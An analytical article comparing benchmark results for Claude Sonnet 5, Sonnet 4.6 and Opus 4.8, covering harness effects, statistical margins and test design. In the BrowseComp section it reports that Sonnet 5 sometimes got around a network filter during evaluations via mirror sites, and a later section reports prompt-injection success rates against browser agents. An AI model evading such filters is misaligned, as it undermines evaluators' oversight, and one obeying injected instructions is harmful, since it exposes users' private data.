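Vellum also labeled Sonnet 4.6's 67.0% as a Terminus 2 score, although Snorkel AI reports only 51.5% for that model in Terminus 2. Vellum had labeled the 74.6% correctly a month earlier in its post about Opus 4.8, where it also warned that Terminal-Bench is "sensitive to harness choice".

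R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026) lists Opus 4.8 at 82.7% in mini-SWE-agent, a figure taken from Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. With that score, Opus 4.8 was 2.3 points ahead of Sonnet 5, whereas Vellum had it 5.8 points behind.

This is still a good result for Sonnet 5, which closed 85% of the gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, compared with 46% on SWE-bench Pro. But R&D World doesn't give the effort level for Opus 4.8, so the three scores used to calculate the 85% may come from different settings.

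The mistake is easy to repeat because Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 have both scored 74.6%, but in different harnesses. Sonnet 5's published 74.6% comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where Opus 4.8 scored 78.9%.

### How much the harness matters

Both the Terminal-Bench leaderboard and Snorkel AI list several models in two harnesses, Terminus 2 and one made by the model's own developer. All of these scores are for version 2.1:

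| Model | Developer's harness | Terminus 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.1% | 36.9% | +29.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.3% | 54.8% | +22.5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 58.5% | 51.5% | +7.0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 74.6% | +4.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3% | 74.4% | −8.1 |

The developer's harness helped four of these models, two of them by a large margin, but Gemini 3 Pro did better without it, so no fixed correction could convert scores from one harness to another. Opus 4.8 scored 4.3 points higher in Claude Code than in Terminus 2. Its lead over Sonnet 5 in Claude Code is also 4.3 points, so the choice of harness could erase that lead or double it.

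Even scores from harnesses with the same name aren't always comparable. Vals AI scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 57.3% in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, while the Terminal-Bench leaderboard lists the same pairing at 83.4%. Neither page explains the 26-point difference. The testers may have used different effort levels, software versions or machines.

Three testers have each published scores for all three Claude models in a single harness:

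| Tester and harness | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, mini-SWE-agent | 67.0% | 80.4% | 82.7% | 85% |
| Terminal-Bench's maintainers, Claude Code | 58.5% | 74.6% | 78.9% | 79% |
| Vals AI, Terminus 2 | 57.3% | 74.5% | 71.9% | 118% |

Sonnet 5 therefore narrowly beats Opus 4.8 in one like-for-like comparison, which uses the harness that Vellum named. Vals AI's percentages are consistent with three attempts at each task, which would mean 199 successes out of 267 for Sonnet 5 and 192 for Opus 4.8.

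Timeouts may account for some of that difference. In Vals AI's runs with Terminus 2, Opus 4.8 averaged 15.5 minutes per task and Sonnet 5 about 10.5. The slower model is more likely to run out of time, though Vals AI doesn't report how often either one did. Vals AI also ran Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, where it averaged only six minutes per task but scored slightly lower, at 69.7%, which counts against this explanation. It may have reasoned less there, but the page doesn't give effort levels.

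### Whether a gap of 4.3 points means anything

Snorkel AI gives the maintainers' scores in Claude Code as 74.6% ± 3.2 for Sonnet 5 and 78.9% ± 2.6 for Opus 4.8. The difference could still be real even though the error ranges overlap, because it's unlikely that one model was very unlucky while the other was very lucky.

Combining the two margins as √(3.2² + 2.6²) gives a margin of about 4.1 points on the difference. Snorkel AI doesn't explain what the ± signs mean for version 2.1. They are probably 95% margins for run-to-run chance, because they are wider than the largest standard errors that chance could produce over 445 attempts, which are about 2.1 points for Sonnet 5 and 1.9 for Opus 4.8. If so, the 4.3-point gap is just large enough to be statistically significant. If the margins are instead standard errors that also allow for the choice of tasks, the 95% margin on the difference could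 be as wide as 8 points, and the gap would be well within it.

Either way, 4.3% of 89 tasks is about four tasks. A different set of 89 could plausibly put the two models level.

The other two gaps, Anthropic's 2.3 points and Vals AI's 2.6, are weaker evidence because both are small enough that they could be due to chance. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified and found that a model's single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. Averaging over three or five runs reduces this variation but doesn't remove it. Opus 4.8 is probably slightly better than Sonnet 5 on version 2.1, but the evidence is too weak to conclude more.

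### The harder versions

By the summer of 2026, the leading models' scores on version 2.1 had bunched together, so the Terminal-Bench team released version 3.0 in July to spread them out again. It has 74 tasks in seven domains, and agents must produce things like formal proofs, chip designs, engineering drawings and sheet music. They can use the internet but are told not to look up solutions. The test script runs in a separate container from the agent, which makes it harder to pass by tampering with the tests.

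The best model solved about 34% of the tasks. In Claude Code, Opus 4.8 scored 21.1% and Sonnet 5 scored 14.6%. The published results don't include a score for Sonnet 4.6, so they can't show how much Sonnet 5 narrowed the gap with Opus 4.8.

Sonnet 5 therefore solved about 95% as many tasks as Opus 4.8 on version 2.1 and only about 69% as many on version 3.0. Sonnet 5 may keep up on ordinary work and fall behind on hard work, but these two ratios don't establish that, because easy tasks that both models solve push the ratio towards 100%.

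Sonnet 5's score on version 2.1 is equivalent to solving 66.4 of the 89 tasks, and Opus 4.8's to solving 70.2. If both models always solve the same 60 tasks, they would have solved 6.4 and 10.2 of the other 29. Sonnet 5 would then have solved 63% as many of those 29 tasks as Opus 4.8, which is close to its ratio on version 3.0. The newer test may simply have removed tasks that both models solve, which had made an existing difference look smaller.

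The gap in relative failure rates was smaller on the newer version. Sonnet 5 failed 20% more often than Opus 4.8 on version 2.1 and 8% more often on version 3.0. Opus 4.8's lead was equivalent to about four tasks out of 89 on version 2.1 and five out of 74 on version 3.0.

Version 3.0 gives firmer evidence that Opus 4.8 is ahead. At five attempts per task, the scores amount to roughly 54 successes for Sonnet 5 and 78 for Opus 4.8, out of about 370 attempts each. The 6.5-point gap is more than twice its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to run-to-run chance. Customers might hardly notice the difference on routine terminal jobs, but on jobs at the limit of what these models can do, Opus 4.8 would finish about half again as many.

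Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 grew from 4.9 points on version 2.1 to 12.7 on the harder tasks of version 3.0. Opus 4.8's lead over Sonnet 5 grew less, from 4.3 points to 6.5.

Version 4.0 followed in August. The maintainers removed eight tasks, revised about 20 of the remaining 66 and raised every time limit to eight hours. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* reports 23.6% ± 3.6 for Opus 4.8 and 12.4% ± 3.1 for Sonnet 5, both in Claude Code at max effort. Sonnet 5 solved 53% as many tasks as Opus 4.8, and this time the 11.2-point gap is larger than the two margins combined.

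Some of that gap may come from the test's settings. The Terminal-Bench team found that Sonnet 5 sometimes ran out of time, even with eight hours, and sometimes exceeded its output limit, the number of tokens a model may write in one reply. The team had not turned on a setting that raises this limit to 128,000 tokens, and said this might have helped. Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens over the whole run, more than three times as many as Opus 4.8.

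It is hard to say how many points Sonnet 5 lost because of this. But the timeouts and overlong replies aren't due only to the harness. Opus 4.8 ran in the same harness with the same eight hours and solved nearly twice as many tasks, and a customer who leaves the output limit at its default could run into the same errors with Sonnet 5.

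## Computer use and web search

Many everyday programs can't be controlled with typed commands, so an agent has to read the screen and use a mouse and keyboard. At launch, Anthropic argued for Sonnet 5 partly with results from OSWorld-Verified, which tests this skill, and BrowseComp, which tests web research. Sonnet 5 matched Opus 4.8 on BrowseComp. On OSWorld-Verified, it scored 2.2 points below Opus 4.8 and only 2.7 points above Sonnet 4.6.

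| | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 78.5% | 81.2% | 83.4% | 55% |
| BrowseComp, one agent | 76.2% | 84.7% | 84.3% | 105% |
| BrowseComp, several agents | – | 86.6% | 88.5% | – |

Anthropic ran both tests itself, at max effort. The Sonnet scores come from its card for Sonnet 5, and the Opus scores come from its card for Opus 4.8, published a month earlier.

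### How OSWorld-Verified works

Researchers at the University of Hong Kong and three other institutions built the original OSWorld. According to the project's website, *OSWorld*, a major upgrade in July 2025 fixed faulty examples that users had reported and gave the test its current name. The test has 361 tasks in real software, such as the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite and the VS Code editor. The programs run on a simulated computer with Ubuntu, a version of Linux.

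The harness prepares the computer for a task and gives the model an instruction and a screenshot. The model replies with an action, such as clicking a point or typing text. The harness carries out the action and sends back a new screenshot, and this repeats until the model stops or reaches 100 steps. A script then checks the state of the computer.

Suppose the task is to delete the tracking data that one online shop has stored in Chrome. The agent has to open the browser's menu, find the right settings page, search for the shop and press the delete button. The script then checks Chrome's stored data for anything left from the shop, regardless of the steps the agent took. If it checks nothing else, an agent that deleted every website's data would also pass, much as a clumsy patch can pass on SWE-bench.

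### The restated score for Sonnet 4.6

In February, Anthropic reported a score of 72.5% for Sonnet 4.6, just below the 72.7% of Opus 4.6. Four months later, it reported 78.5% for the same Sonnet model, after repairing its zoom tool and raising the limit on tokens per turn.

The zoom tool had malfunctioned when the model sent several actions in one batch. The old token limit may have mattered because a model at max effort can think at length, and the limit could have cut it off before it chose an action. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the six points came from each correction.

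Sonnet 5 scores 81.2%, a like-for-like gain of 2.7 points over Sonnet 4.6. Using Sonnet 4.6's February figure as the baseline overstates the gain at 8.7 points, more than three times as large. It also raises the share of the gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 that Sonnet 5 closes from 55% to 80%, because it places Sonnet 4.6 much further behind Opus 4.8.

The gain is smaller than that of the previous release, when Sonnet 4.6 beat Sonnet 4.5 by 11.1 points in the old harness. Some of that difference may also have come from the harness, if its faults hurt one model more than the other.

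### A crowded test

Averaged over five runs, Sonnet 5's 2.7-point lead over Sonnet 4.6 is about ten tasks out of 361, and Opus 4.8's 2.2-point lead over Sonnet 5 is about eight. With 1,805 attempts per model, chance could produce a difference of up to about 2.5 points between two models scoring at this level. That is an upper limit, since agents tend to pass or fail the same tasks each time. Sonnet 5 is therefore probably better than Sonnet 4.6 at using a desktop and probably a little worse than Opus 4.8, but neither difference is certain. If Sonnet 5's true score were one point higher or lower, it would have closed 76% or 35% of the gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8.

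OpenAI reports 78.7% for GPT-5.5, and Google reports 78.4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. These two and the three Claude models all score about 80%, within five points of each other, so the test can't separate them well.

It also has a modest human baseline. *Agents that can actually drive your computer*, a gentic.news page that collects scores from leaderboards and companies, puts human experts at 72.4% and about ten models above that. Sonnet 4.6 reached that level in February even with the faulty harness, but Anthropic wrote when announcing the model that it "certainly still lags behind the most skilled humans at using computers". A score above the baseline therefore doesn't show that Sonnet 5 can replace a skilled office worker.

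### Longer desktop jobs

*OSWorld2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026), which introduces a successor to OSWorld, argues that existing desktop tests fail to capture the realism, complexity and length of everyday computer work. The new test came out on 26 June, four days before Sonnet 5. Its 108 tasks take people a median of about 1.6 hours. Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 on the original OSWorld.

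According to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, each task has many weighted checkpoints, and an agent completes the task only if it passes all of them. The leaderboard also gives a partial score, the average share of checkpoints passed, which can be much higher than the completion rate. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page lists Opus 5, the successor to Opus 4.8, with a partial score of 77.7% and a completion rate of 44.3%. Someone who leaves an agent alone with a two-hour job will care mostly about the completion rate.

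Sonnet 4.6 did much worse. The test's makers ran it at medium thinking with a budget of 500 steps, and it completed ten of 108 tasks (9.3%), according to Steel.dev's leaderboard page, *OSWorld 2.0*. The same model completes nearly four in five tasks on OSWorld-Verified.

Task length alone could sharply lower completion rates. As a rough estimate, if every action carries the same small, independent risk of ruining the task, an agent that completes 78.5% of 30-action tasks would complete about 8% of 318-action tasks (0.785 to the power of 318/30, or 10.6). That is close to Sonnet 4.6's actual result. The same formula gives 11% for Sonnet 5 and 15% for Opus 4.8, so Opus 4.8 would complete a third more long tasks than Sonnet 5 despite leading by only 2.2 points on short ones.

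The close fit for Sonnet 4.6 may be luck, because agents can notice and undo mistakes, and the new tasks are harder as well as longer. Still, Opus 4.8's lead over Sonnet 5 is wider on SWE-bench Pro (6.0 points) than on the easier SWE-bench Verified (3.4 points), and the near-tie on OSWorld-Verified isn't evidence that harder desktop tasks would break this pattern.

### How BrowseComp works

BrowseComp, which OpenAI published in 2025, has 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find on the open web but easy to check. A question might ask for the title of a conference paper whose first author studied at one university and whose fourth author studied at another. No single search combines those clues, so the agent has to list candidates and check whether each one fits.

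Anthropic gave Sonnet 5 a search tool, a tool for opening pages and a place to run code. The model could also write small programs that called the search tools and filtered the results, so that only relevant text entered its context.

The agent can use up to 10 million tokens per question, and the harness compacts its context every 200,000 tokens, so it would summarise the agent's earlier work roughly 50 times if the agent used its whole allowance. BrowseComp therefore partly tests how well these summaries preserve earlier findings. If a summary omits that the agent has ruled out a candidate, the agent may research the same person again.

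Because the test is public, some websites post its questions and answers. Anthropic uses a blocklist to keep the agent away from these pages, but blocklists miss some. In the March recheck that lowered Sonnet 4.6's single-agent score by 0.7 points, Anthropic found nine more questions that the model had solved in unintended ways. It found 11 such cases in a run with several agents. After Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the agents still solved five of them. Leaked answers had inflated the scores only slightly.

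Anthropic describes less checking for Sonnet 5 on BrowseComp. The BrowseComp section of its June card mentions only the blocklist. On Humanity's Last Exam, another test with web access, Anthropic also had a model review every transcript for leaked answers. The card also reports that Sonnet 5 occasionally tried to get around a network filter that blocked certain websites during evaluations, for example by using mirror copies of the sites, and that some attempts succeeded. Anthropic calls them rare and doesn't say which evaluations they affected.

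### Level with Opus 4.8 on web search

Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 are effectively level on this test. Sonnet 5 leads by 0.4 points, which amounts to five questions. A few leaked answers could produce that gap, as could chance, even if both scores are averages over five runs.

The improvement over Sonnet 4.6 is 8.5 points, or about 108 questions, which is far too large to explain in the same way. Here too Anthropic had restated Sonnet 4.6's score, after improving the blocklist and using context compaction and adaptive thinking in every run. The restatement added only about two points, so comparing with the earlier 74.0% would overstate the gain by about a quarter, much less than on OSWorld-Verified.

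In its record of the card's July revision, ConductAtlas mentions no change to a BrowseComp score, so 84.7% probably still stands.

This is the clearest support in either test for Anthropic's launch claim that Sonnet 5 can match Opus 4.8 on some tasks at higher effort.

Opus 4.8 moves ahead again when several agents work on each question. In its best-scoring arrangement, a coordinating agent that can't search the web itself assigns parts of the problem to other agents, waits for all of them to report back and then decides what to do next. This raised Opus 4.8's score by 4.2 points, to 88.5%. Sonnet 5 gained only 1.9 points with multiple agents, reaching 86.6%.

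Anthropic had recommended Opus over Sonnet 4.6 for coordinating several agents. These results fit that advice but don't establish that it applies to Sonnet 5. The BrowseComp section of the June card doesn't describe Sonnet 5's setup, and if each score comes from a single run, a 1.9-point difference could be due to chance.

Extra agents can also save time. A team of five Opus 4.8 agents, limited to 5 million tokens in total, scored 85.4% in a fifth of the time a single agent needed. Sonnet 5 working alone scored higher than the 82.1% that a group of Sonnet 4.6 agents achieved in February's harness.

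BrowseComp tests only web research questions that have one short answer. Anthropic also tested Opus 4.8 on two other kinds of web research. On DeepSearchQA, whose 900 questions call for complete lists, Opus 4.8 got 84.8% of the questions fully right. DRACO has 100 research tasks based on real users' requests, and a model grades the reports for accuracy, depth, presentation and citations. Opus 4.8 scored 80.4%. The Sonnet 5 card has no results for either test, so the evidence that Sonnet 5 equals Opus 4.8 at web research doesn't cover compiling lists or writing reports.

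### Why the desktop gain was smaller

Sonnet 5 failed 36% fewer BrowseComp questions than Sonnet 4.6, but only 13% fewer OSWorld-Verified tasks. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference.

Part of the reason may be that persistence helps more in web search than in desktop work. An agent that opens the wrong page loses some tokens but can try another. Anthropic found that BrowseComp scores generally rise when models can use more tokens, so a model with weaker judgment can compensate by checking more candidates. Opus 4.8's lead also nearly disappears on Humanity's Last Exam when both models have web tools. On a desktop, a wrong click can overwrite a file or change a setting, and more thinking afterwards won't necessarily repair the damage. The limit of 100 steps probably matters less, because the average task takes only about 30.

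Desktop work also requires the agent to read small text in screenshots and click on exactly the right spot, whereas most of what it reads in a web search arrives as text. Sonnet 5 seems to be weaker than Opus 4.8 at using images. Of the four versions of SWE-bench, it trailed Opus 4.8 by the most on the one that includes images.

ScreenSpot-Pro is a more direct test of vision. A model must locate buttons and other controls in screenshots of professional software, where the target fills less than 0.1% of the screen on average. Opus 4.8 found 82.3% of the targets unaided and 87.9% when it could use Python to examine the image. Anthropic doesn't report a score in the Sonnet 5 card, so vision remains a plausible explanation without direct evidence.

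Faulty tasks could also be making the progress look smaller than it is. If 10 of every 100 OSWorld-Verified tasks were impossible to pass, Sonnet 4.6 would have failed 11.5 of the other 90 and Sonnet 5 would have failed 8.8, a 23% reduction in failures instead of 13%. That would still be smaller than the reduction on BrowseComp, even if every BrowseComp question were sound.

Sonnet 5 scores 0.4 points higher than Opus 4.8 on one test and 2.2 points lower on the other, but chance alone could produce a difference of that size between the two results. The data are consistent with Sonnet 5 being very slightly behind Opus 4.8 on both.

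### Hostile instructions in web pages

An agent browsing unattended may open a page where an attacker has hidden instructions, such as an order to send the user's private emails to a stranger. Anthropic reports that in 129 browser scenarios with ten attacks each, and with thinking turned on, Sonnet 5 followed the attacker in 0.9% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for Opus 4.8 and 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6. With the safeguards Anthropic uses in its browser products, no attack on Sonnet 5 succeeded and only one on Opus 4.8 did, so Sonnet 5's advantage matters most to developers who build browser agents without those safeguards.

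## Reasoning, mathematics and the reading of charts

Sonnet 5 may have matched Opus 4.8 on BrowseComp because a model can make up for gaps in its knowledge there by checking more pages. If so, Sonnet 5 should come close to Opus 4.8 wherever it can search, compute and check its work, and fall short where it must know the answer or reason it out unaided. Anthropic ran several tests of knowledge and vision both with and without tools. The results support this explanation for web search but are mixed for tools that only run code.

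### Humanity's Last Exam

The 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam cover dozens of subjects, and some include images. They are meant to be hard even for specialists and difficult to answer with a quick web search.

Without tools, the model can only think and then answer. Tools let it search the web and run code, as on BrowseComp. Suppose a question names a rare mineral and asks for a quantity that depends on how its atoms are arranged. The model can look up the arrangement and do the arithmetic in Python if it has tools. Otherwise, it has to remember the arrangement and work through the arithmetic in its own text.

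| | Sonnet 5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without tools | 43.2% | 34.6% | 49.8% | 57% |
| With tools | 57.4% | 46.8% | 57.9% | 95% |
| Gain from tools | +14.2 | +12.2 | +8.1 | |

Anthropic had tested Opus 4.8 a month earlier with the same tools, million-token limit and grader. Even if each score comes from a single run, differences of more than about 2.8 points would rarely arise by chance. Opus 4.8's 6.6-point lead without tools is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, while its 0.5-point lead with tools, about 12 questions, is effectively a tie.

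Opus 4.8 gained the least from the tools, probably because it already knew more of the facts that a search would find. But prior knowledge can't fully explain the differences between the models. With tools, Sonnet 5 gained 25% of the points it had missed without them (14.2 / 56.8), compared with 19% for Sonnet 4.6 and 16% for Opus 4.8. Sonnet 4.6 had missed the most questions and presumably had the most to look up, yet it gained a smaller share than Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 is probably also better at using the tools, which fits its large gain on BrowseComp.

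Anthropic later reported that Opus 5 scored 64.7% with tools, so faulty questions did not cause the tie by limiting every model to about 58%.

Leaked answers are harder to rule out. Anthropic used a blocklist here too and marked an answer wrong if a transcript review confirmed a leak. By July, it had added more than a dozen entries to the blocklist, including a mirror of Hugging Face, which hosts AI test data. The June list therefore missed some sources, though the transcript review may have caught answers taken from them. The list used for Opus 4.8 in May was probably no stricter, so there is no particular reason to think that leaks favored Sonnet 5.

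Artificial Analysis measured a 10-point gain over Sonnet 4.6 on the same exam, close to Anthropic's 8.6 points without tools and 10.6 with them.

### Olympiad proofs and research problems

The exam mixes questions that need an obscure fact with questions that need a long chain of reasoning. Mathematics tests reasoning more directly.

The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) is a two-day, six-problem contest for high school students. Contestants must write full proofs, not just final answers. The 2026 contest took place in March, after Anthropic had collected almost all of Sonnet 5's pretraining data, so the model is unlikely to have seen the solutions.

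Anthropic had Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite each proof before it was marked. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview then each scored the rewritten version against a rubric, and the proof received the lowest of the three scores.

Sonnet 5 scored 79.5%, averaged over ten attempts at each problem, compared with 55.0% for Sonnet 4.6 and 96.7% for Opus 4.8. It closed 59% of the gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, but still lost about six times as many marks as Opus 4.8.

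There are only six problems, so each is worth 16.7 points, slightly less than Opus 4.8's lead of 17.2. Sonnet 5 may be generally weaker at proofs, or it may have failed just one problem that Opus 4.8 solved. Anthropic doesn't give scores for each problem.

Anthropic later had the same three judges mark Opus 5's proofs for the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Human experts checked six proofs and agreed with the judges on all of them. But all six were correct, so the check didn't test how well the judges catch mistakes.

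Opus 4.8's large lead on the USAMO test fits the idea that Sonnet 5 falls short when it reasons unaided, since Anthropic mentions no tools for that test. But Sonnet 5's unaided reasoning can't be uniformly weak, because it beat Opus 4.7 by 10 points on the same proofs despite trailing it on all four versions of SWE-bench. Anthropic reported 69.3% for Opus 4.7 on USAMO, under settings similar to Sonnet 5's.

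The group MathArena maintains ArXivMath, a set of problems it extracts from the summaries of recent research papers. Each problem has a single final answer. In Anthropic's test on 81 problems from April and May 2026, Sonnet 5 solved 65.7% without tools and 72.2% with them. Opus 4.8 solved about 71% of the same problems without tools. Anthropic had earlier reported a score of 71.8% for Opus 4.8 on 71 problems from March and April.

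Anthropic doesn't report a score for Opus 4.8 with tools, so it's unclear whether tools bring Sonnet 5 level with it here too. The gap without tools is also uncertain, because with 81 problems and four attempts at each, chance could produce a difference of up to about 7 points.

CritPt tests research-level physics. Epoch AI says more than 50 physicists wrote the problems, which are unpublished and modeled on entry-level research projects. Artificial Analysis runs 70 of them without an agent harness, so the model has no tools, according to the company's *CritPt Benchmark*.

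Artificial Analysis reported a score of 17% for Sonnet 5, which solved about 12 problems. Sonnet 4.6 scored 14 points lower and solved about two. Opus 4.8 remained ahead of both, but the company's post on Sonnet 5 doesn't give Opus 4.8's score. The gain over Sonnet 4.6 is strong evidence that Sonnet 5 improved at reasoning as well as at using tools. Every model is still far from mastering the subject. The best score is 35.7%, from the much newer Claude Fable 5.2.

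### Charts, documents and machine parts

Anthropic also ran four tests of reading images and documents, both with and without letting the model run Python and crop images.

With these tools, the model can measure a value on a chart instead of estimating it by eye. If a bar has no label, the model can crop the chart to see the axis clearly and then use code to find the top of the bar. If the axis has 0 at pixel row 500 and 100 at row 100, a bar that ends at row 240 has a value of 100 × (500 − 240) / (500 − 100) = 65.

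| | Sonnet 5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartMuseum, without tools | 70.1% | 59.3% | 75.8% | 65% |
| ChartMuseum, with tools | 86.7% | 80.9% | 89.7% | 66% |
| CharXiv, without tools | 77.0% | 71.6% | 80.5% | 61% |
| CharXiv, with tools | 88.3% | 85.3% | 89.9% | 65% |
| GDP.pdf, without tools | 67.5% | 66.9% | about 71% | about 15% |
| GDP.pdf, with tools | 81.6% | 78.6% | about 86% | about 40% |
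| BenchCAD, without tools | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.277 | – |
| BenchCAD, with tools | 0.373 | 0.327 | 0.521 | 24% |

ChartMuseum has 1,162 questions about charts from 184 sources. Many of the questions require comparing unlabeled shapes or following a line. For CharXiv, Anthropic used 1,000 questions about charts in scientific papers. Opus 4.8's lead over Sonnet 5 roughly halves when the models can use tools, from 5.7 to 3.0 points on ChartMuseum and from 3.5 to 1.6 on CharXiv.

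This is weaker support for the idea than it looks, because tools cut each model's failures by about half (between 48% and 57%). Sonnet 5 did not benefit proportionally more than the others. The lead shrank because all three models had fewer failures left, and the share of the gap that Sonnet 5 closed hardly changed.

#### Long documents

GDP.pdf, from the data company Surge AI, has 100 tasks based on professional documents, such as dosage tables that span several pages or figures spread across quarterly filings. The score is the average share of grading criteria that an answer meets. Without tools, Sonnet 5 scored only 0.6 points higher than Sonnet 4.6.

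That small gain may be misleading. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its harness had been cutting off documents longer than 100 pages. After the fix, Opus 4.8 scored 77.5% without tools, about 6 points higher than before, and 84.8% with tools, slightly lower. The fault probably mattered less with tools because the model could open the PDF file. Anthropic gives no corrected score for either Sonnet. Both had been answering questions about pages they never received, which could hide a real difference between them.

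The scores with tools are a better guide, and on these Sonnet 5 scores a little under halfway from Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.8. Even these results only suggest how the models rank, because Anthropic couldn't reproduce the higher scores Surge AI published.

#### Building a part from pictures

In BenchCAD, the model receives images of an industrial part from several angles and writes code that builds a three-dimensional copy. The grader splits space into small cubes, then divides the number filled by both shapes by the number filled by at least one. A perfect copy scores 1, and a copy that has the same volume as the original but overlaps only half of it scores 0.33.

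Without tools, the three models score almost the same because they all do badly. With tools, a model can build its part, look at the result and correct the code. Tools raised Sonnet 5's score by 0.107 and Opus 4.8's by 0.244. For shapes of equal volume, their scores with tools correspond to an overlap of about 54% for Sonnet 5 and 69% for Opus 4.8.

Tools widened the gap between Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 from negligible to large, which is the clearest evidence against the idea that Sonnet 5 catches up when it can compute and check its work. A picture of the finished part helps only if the model can see what is wrong and work out which line of code to change, and Opus 4.8 seems much better at that.

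### Which tools close the gap

Anthropic compared Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 on a group of life-science tests in its card for Opus 5 and listed the tools available in each. Together with the earlier results, they separate web search from code:

| Tools available | Sonnet 5's score minus Opus 4.8's, in points |
|---|---|
| Web search and code | Fixing laboratory protocols +2.7; BrowseComp +0.4; Humanity's Last Exam −0.5; extending laboratory protocols −1.8 |
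| Code without web search | Gene activity in tissue +1.2; biology puzzles that experts solved −1.0; CharXiv −1.6; gene activity in single cells −2.0; ChartMuseum −3.0; effects of protein mutations −3.4; biology puzzles that experts couldn't solve −8.3; organic chemistry −9.8; BenchCAD −14.8 |
| None | BenchCAD −1.1; CharXiv −3.5; ChartMuseum −5.7; Humanity's Last Exam −6.6; designing proteins −10.8; USAMO −17.2 |

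(BenchCAD scores are multiplied by 100 here. GDP.pdf is left out because of the harness fault, and ArXivMath because Opus 4.8 has no score with tools.)

All four tests with web search fit the idea, since the two models score within 3 points of each other on every one. Most of the results without tools also fit, especially USAMO and protein design. The near-tie on BenchCAD without tools is an exception, but the scores are too low to be evidence of equal skill.

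With code alone, Sonnet 5 is close to Opus 4.8 on routine analysis of gene activity, where the steps are fairly standard, but far behind on organic chemistry, the harder biology puzzles and BenchCAD. Coding agents can also run programs and check the results, yet Opus 4.8 leads Sonnet 5 by 6 points on SWE-bench Pro.

Sonnet 5 seems to catch up with Opus 4.8 when it lacks a fact that it can look up. Web access helps less when the hard part is deciding what to do. For example, Opus 4.8 kept a clear lead on Terminal-Bench 3.0 even though agents could use the internet.

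## Office and tool-use tasks marked against fixed criteria

Much office work involves steps that need little knowledge individually, but it is hard to get every detail right across several programs. Anthropic's card for Sonnet 5 includes four tests of such work, all marked against conditions set in advance. Sonnet 5 scored between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 on all four. It usually closed about half the gap between the two models, but this ranged from 80% on a test of business processes to 8% on a small set of private legal tasks.

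| | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon, single attempt | 49.4% | 54.3% | 59.9% | 47% |
| Toolathlon, three out of three | 38.0% | 40.7% | 48.1% | 27% |
| AutomationBench | 5.3% | 13.5% | 15.5% | 80% |
| Legal Agent Benchmark, public tasks | 8.0% | 8.9% | 9.6% | 57% |
| Legal Agent Benchmark, private tasks | 5.4% | 5.8% | 10.4% | 8% |
| OfficeQA | 68.7% | 73.3% | 77.6% | 52% |
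| OfficeQA Pro | 53.4% | 59.4% | 66.2% | 47% |

### Toolathlon and consistency

*The Tool Decathlon* (Li et al., 2025) describes Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks in office work, online retail, data analysis and web research that gives the agent 604 tools from 32 applications. The instructions are often vague on purpose, because real requests tend to be. If a shop owner asks an agent to chase up late orders, for example, the agent has to work out which orders are late, find the customers' addresses and write to each of them. A script then checks the files and the state of the applications, including side effects such as an email to a customer whose order arrived on time.

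Anthropic ran each model three times on every task at max effort. It reported pass@1, Pass³ and a third figure, Pass@3, which is the share of tasks that a model solved at least once. Together, these three numbers reveal how often each model succeeded on how many tasks. Sonnet 5 solved 44 tasks every time (40.7% of 108) and 68 at least once (63.0%), and it succeeded in 176 of its 324 attempts (54.3%). The 44 reliable tasks account for 132 of those successes. The other 44 successes came from 24 tasks, so Sonnet 5 must have solved 20 of them twice and four of them once. The same arithmetic works for the other two models:

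| Successes in three attempts | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 41 tasks | 44 tasks | 52 tasks |
| Two | 13 | 20 | 17 |
| One | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| None | 43 | 40 | 35 |

The two Sonnets differ most in the middle rows, where Sonnet 5 solved many more tasks twice and many fewer only once. This raises pass@1 but not Pass³, so Sonnet 5 closed 47% of Sonnet 4.6's gap to Opus 4.8 on single attempts but only 27% on succeeding every time.

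The difference matters most for unsupervised work. If someone checks the result, a failed attempt wastes a little time and the agent can try again. But a company might try a weekly task once, see it succeed and put it on a schedule. Judging by these results, the next two runs would both succeed 75% of the time with Sonnet 5, 77% with Sonnet 4.6 and 80% with Opus 4.8 (Pass³ divided by pass@1). Sonnet 5 can do more tasks than Sonnet 4.6, but one successful trial is no better at predicting whether the next runs will succeed.

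Newer Opus models are not always more consistent. Opus 4.7's pass@1 was 59.3%, slightly lower than Opus 4.8's, but it solved 57 tasks every time, five more than Opus 4.8. After one success, Opus 4.7 had an 89% chance of two more.

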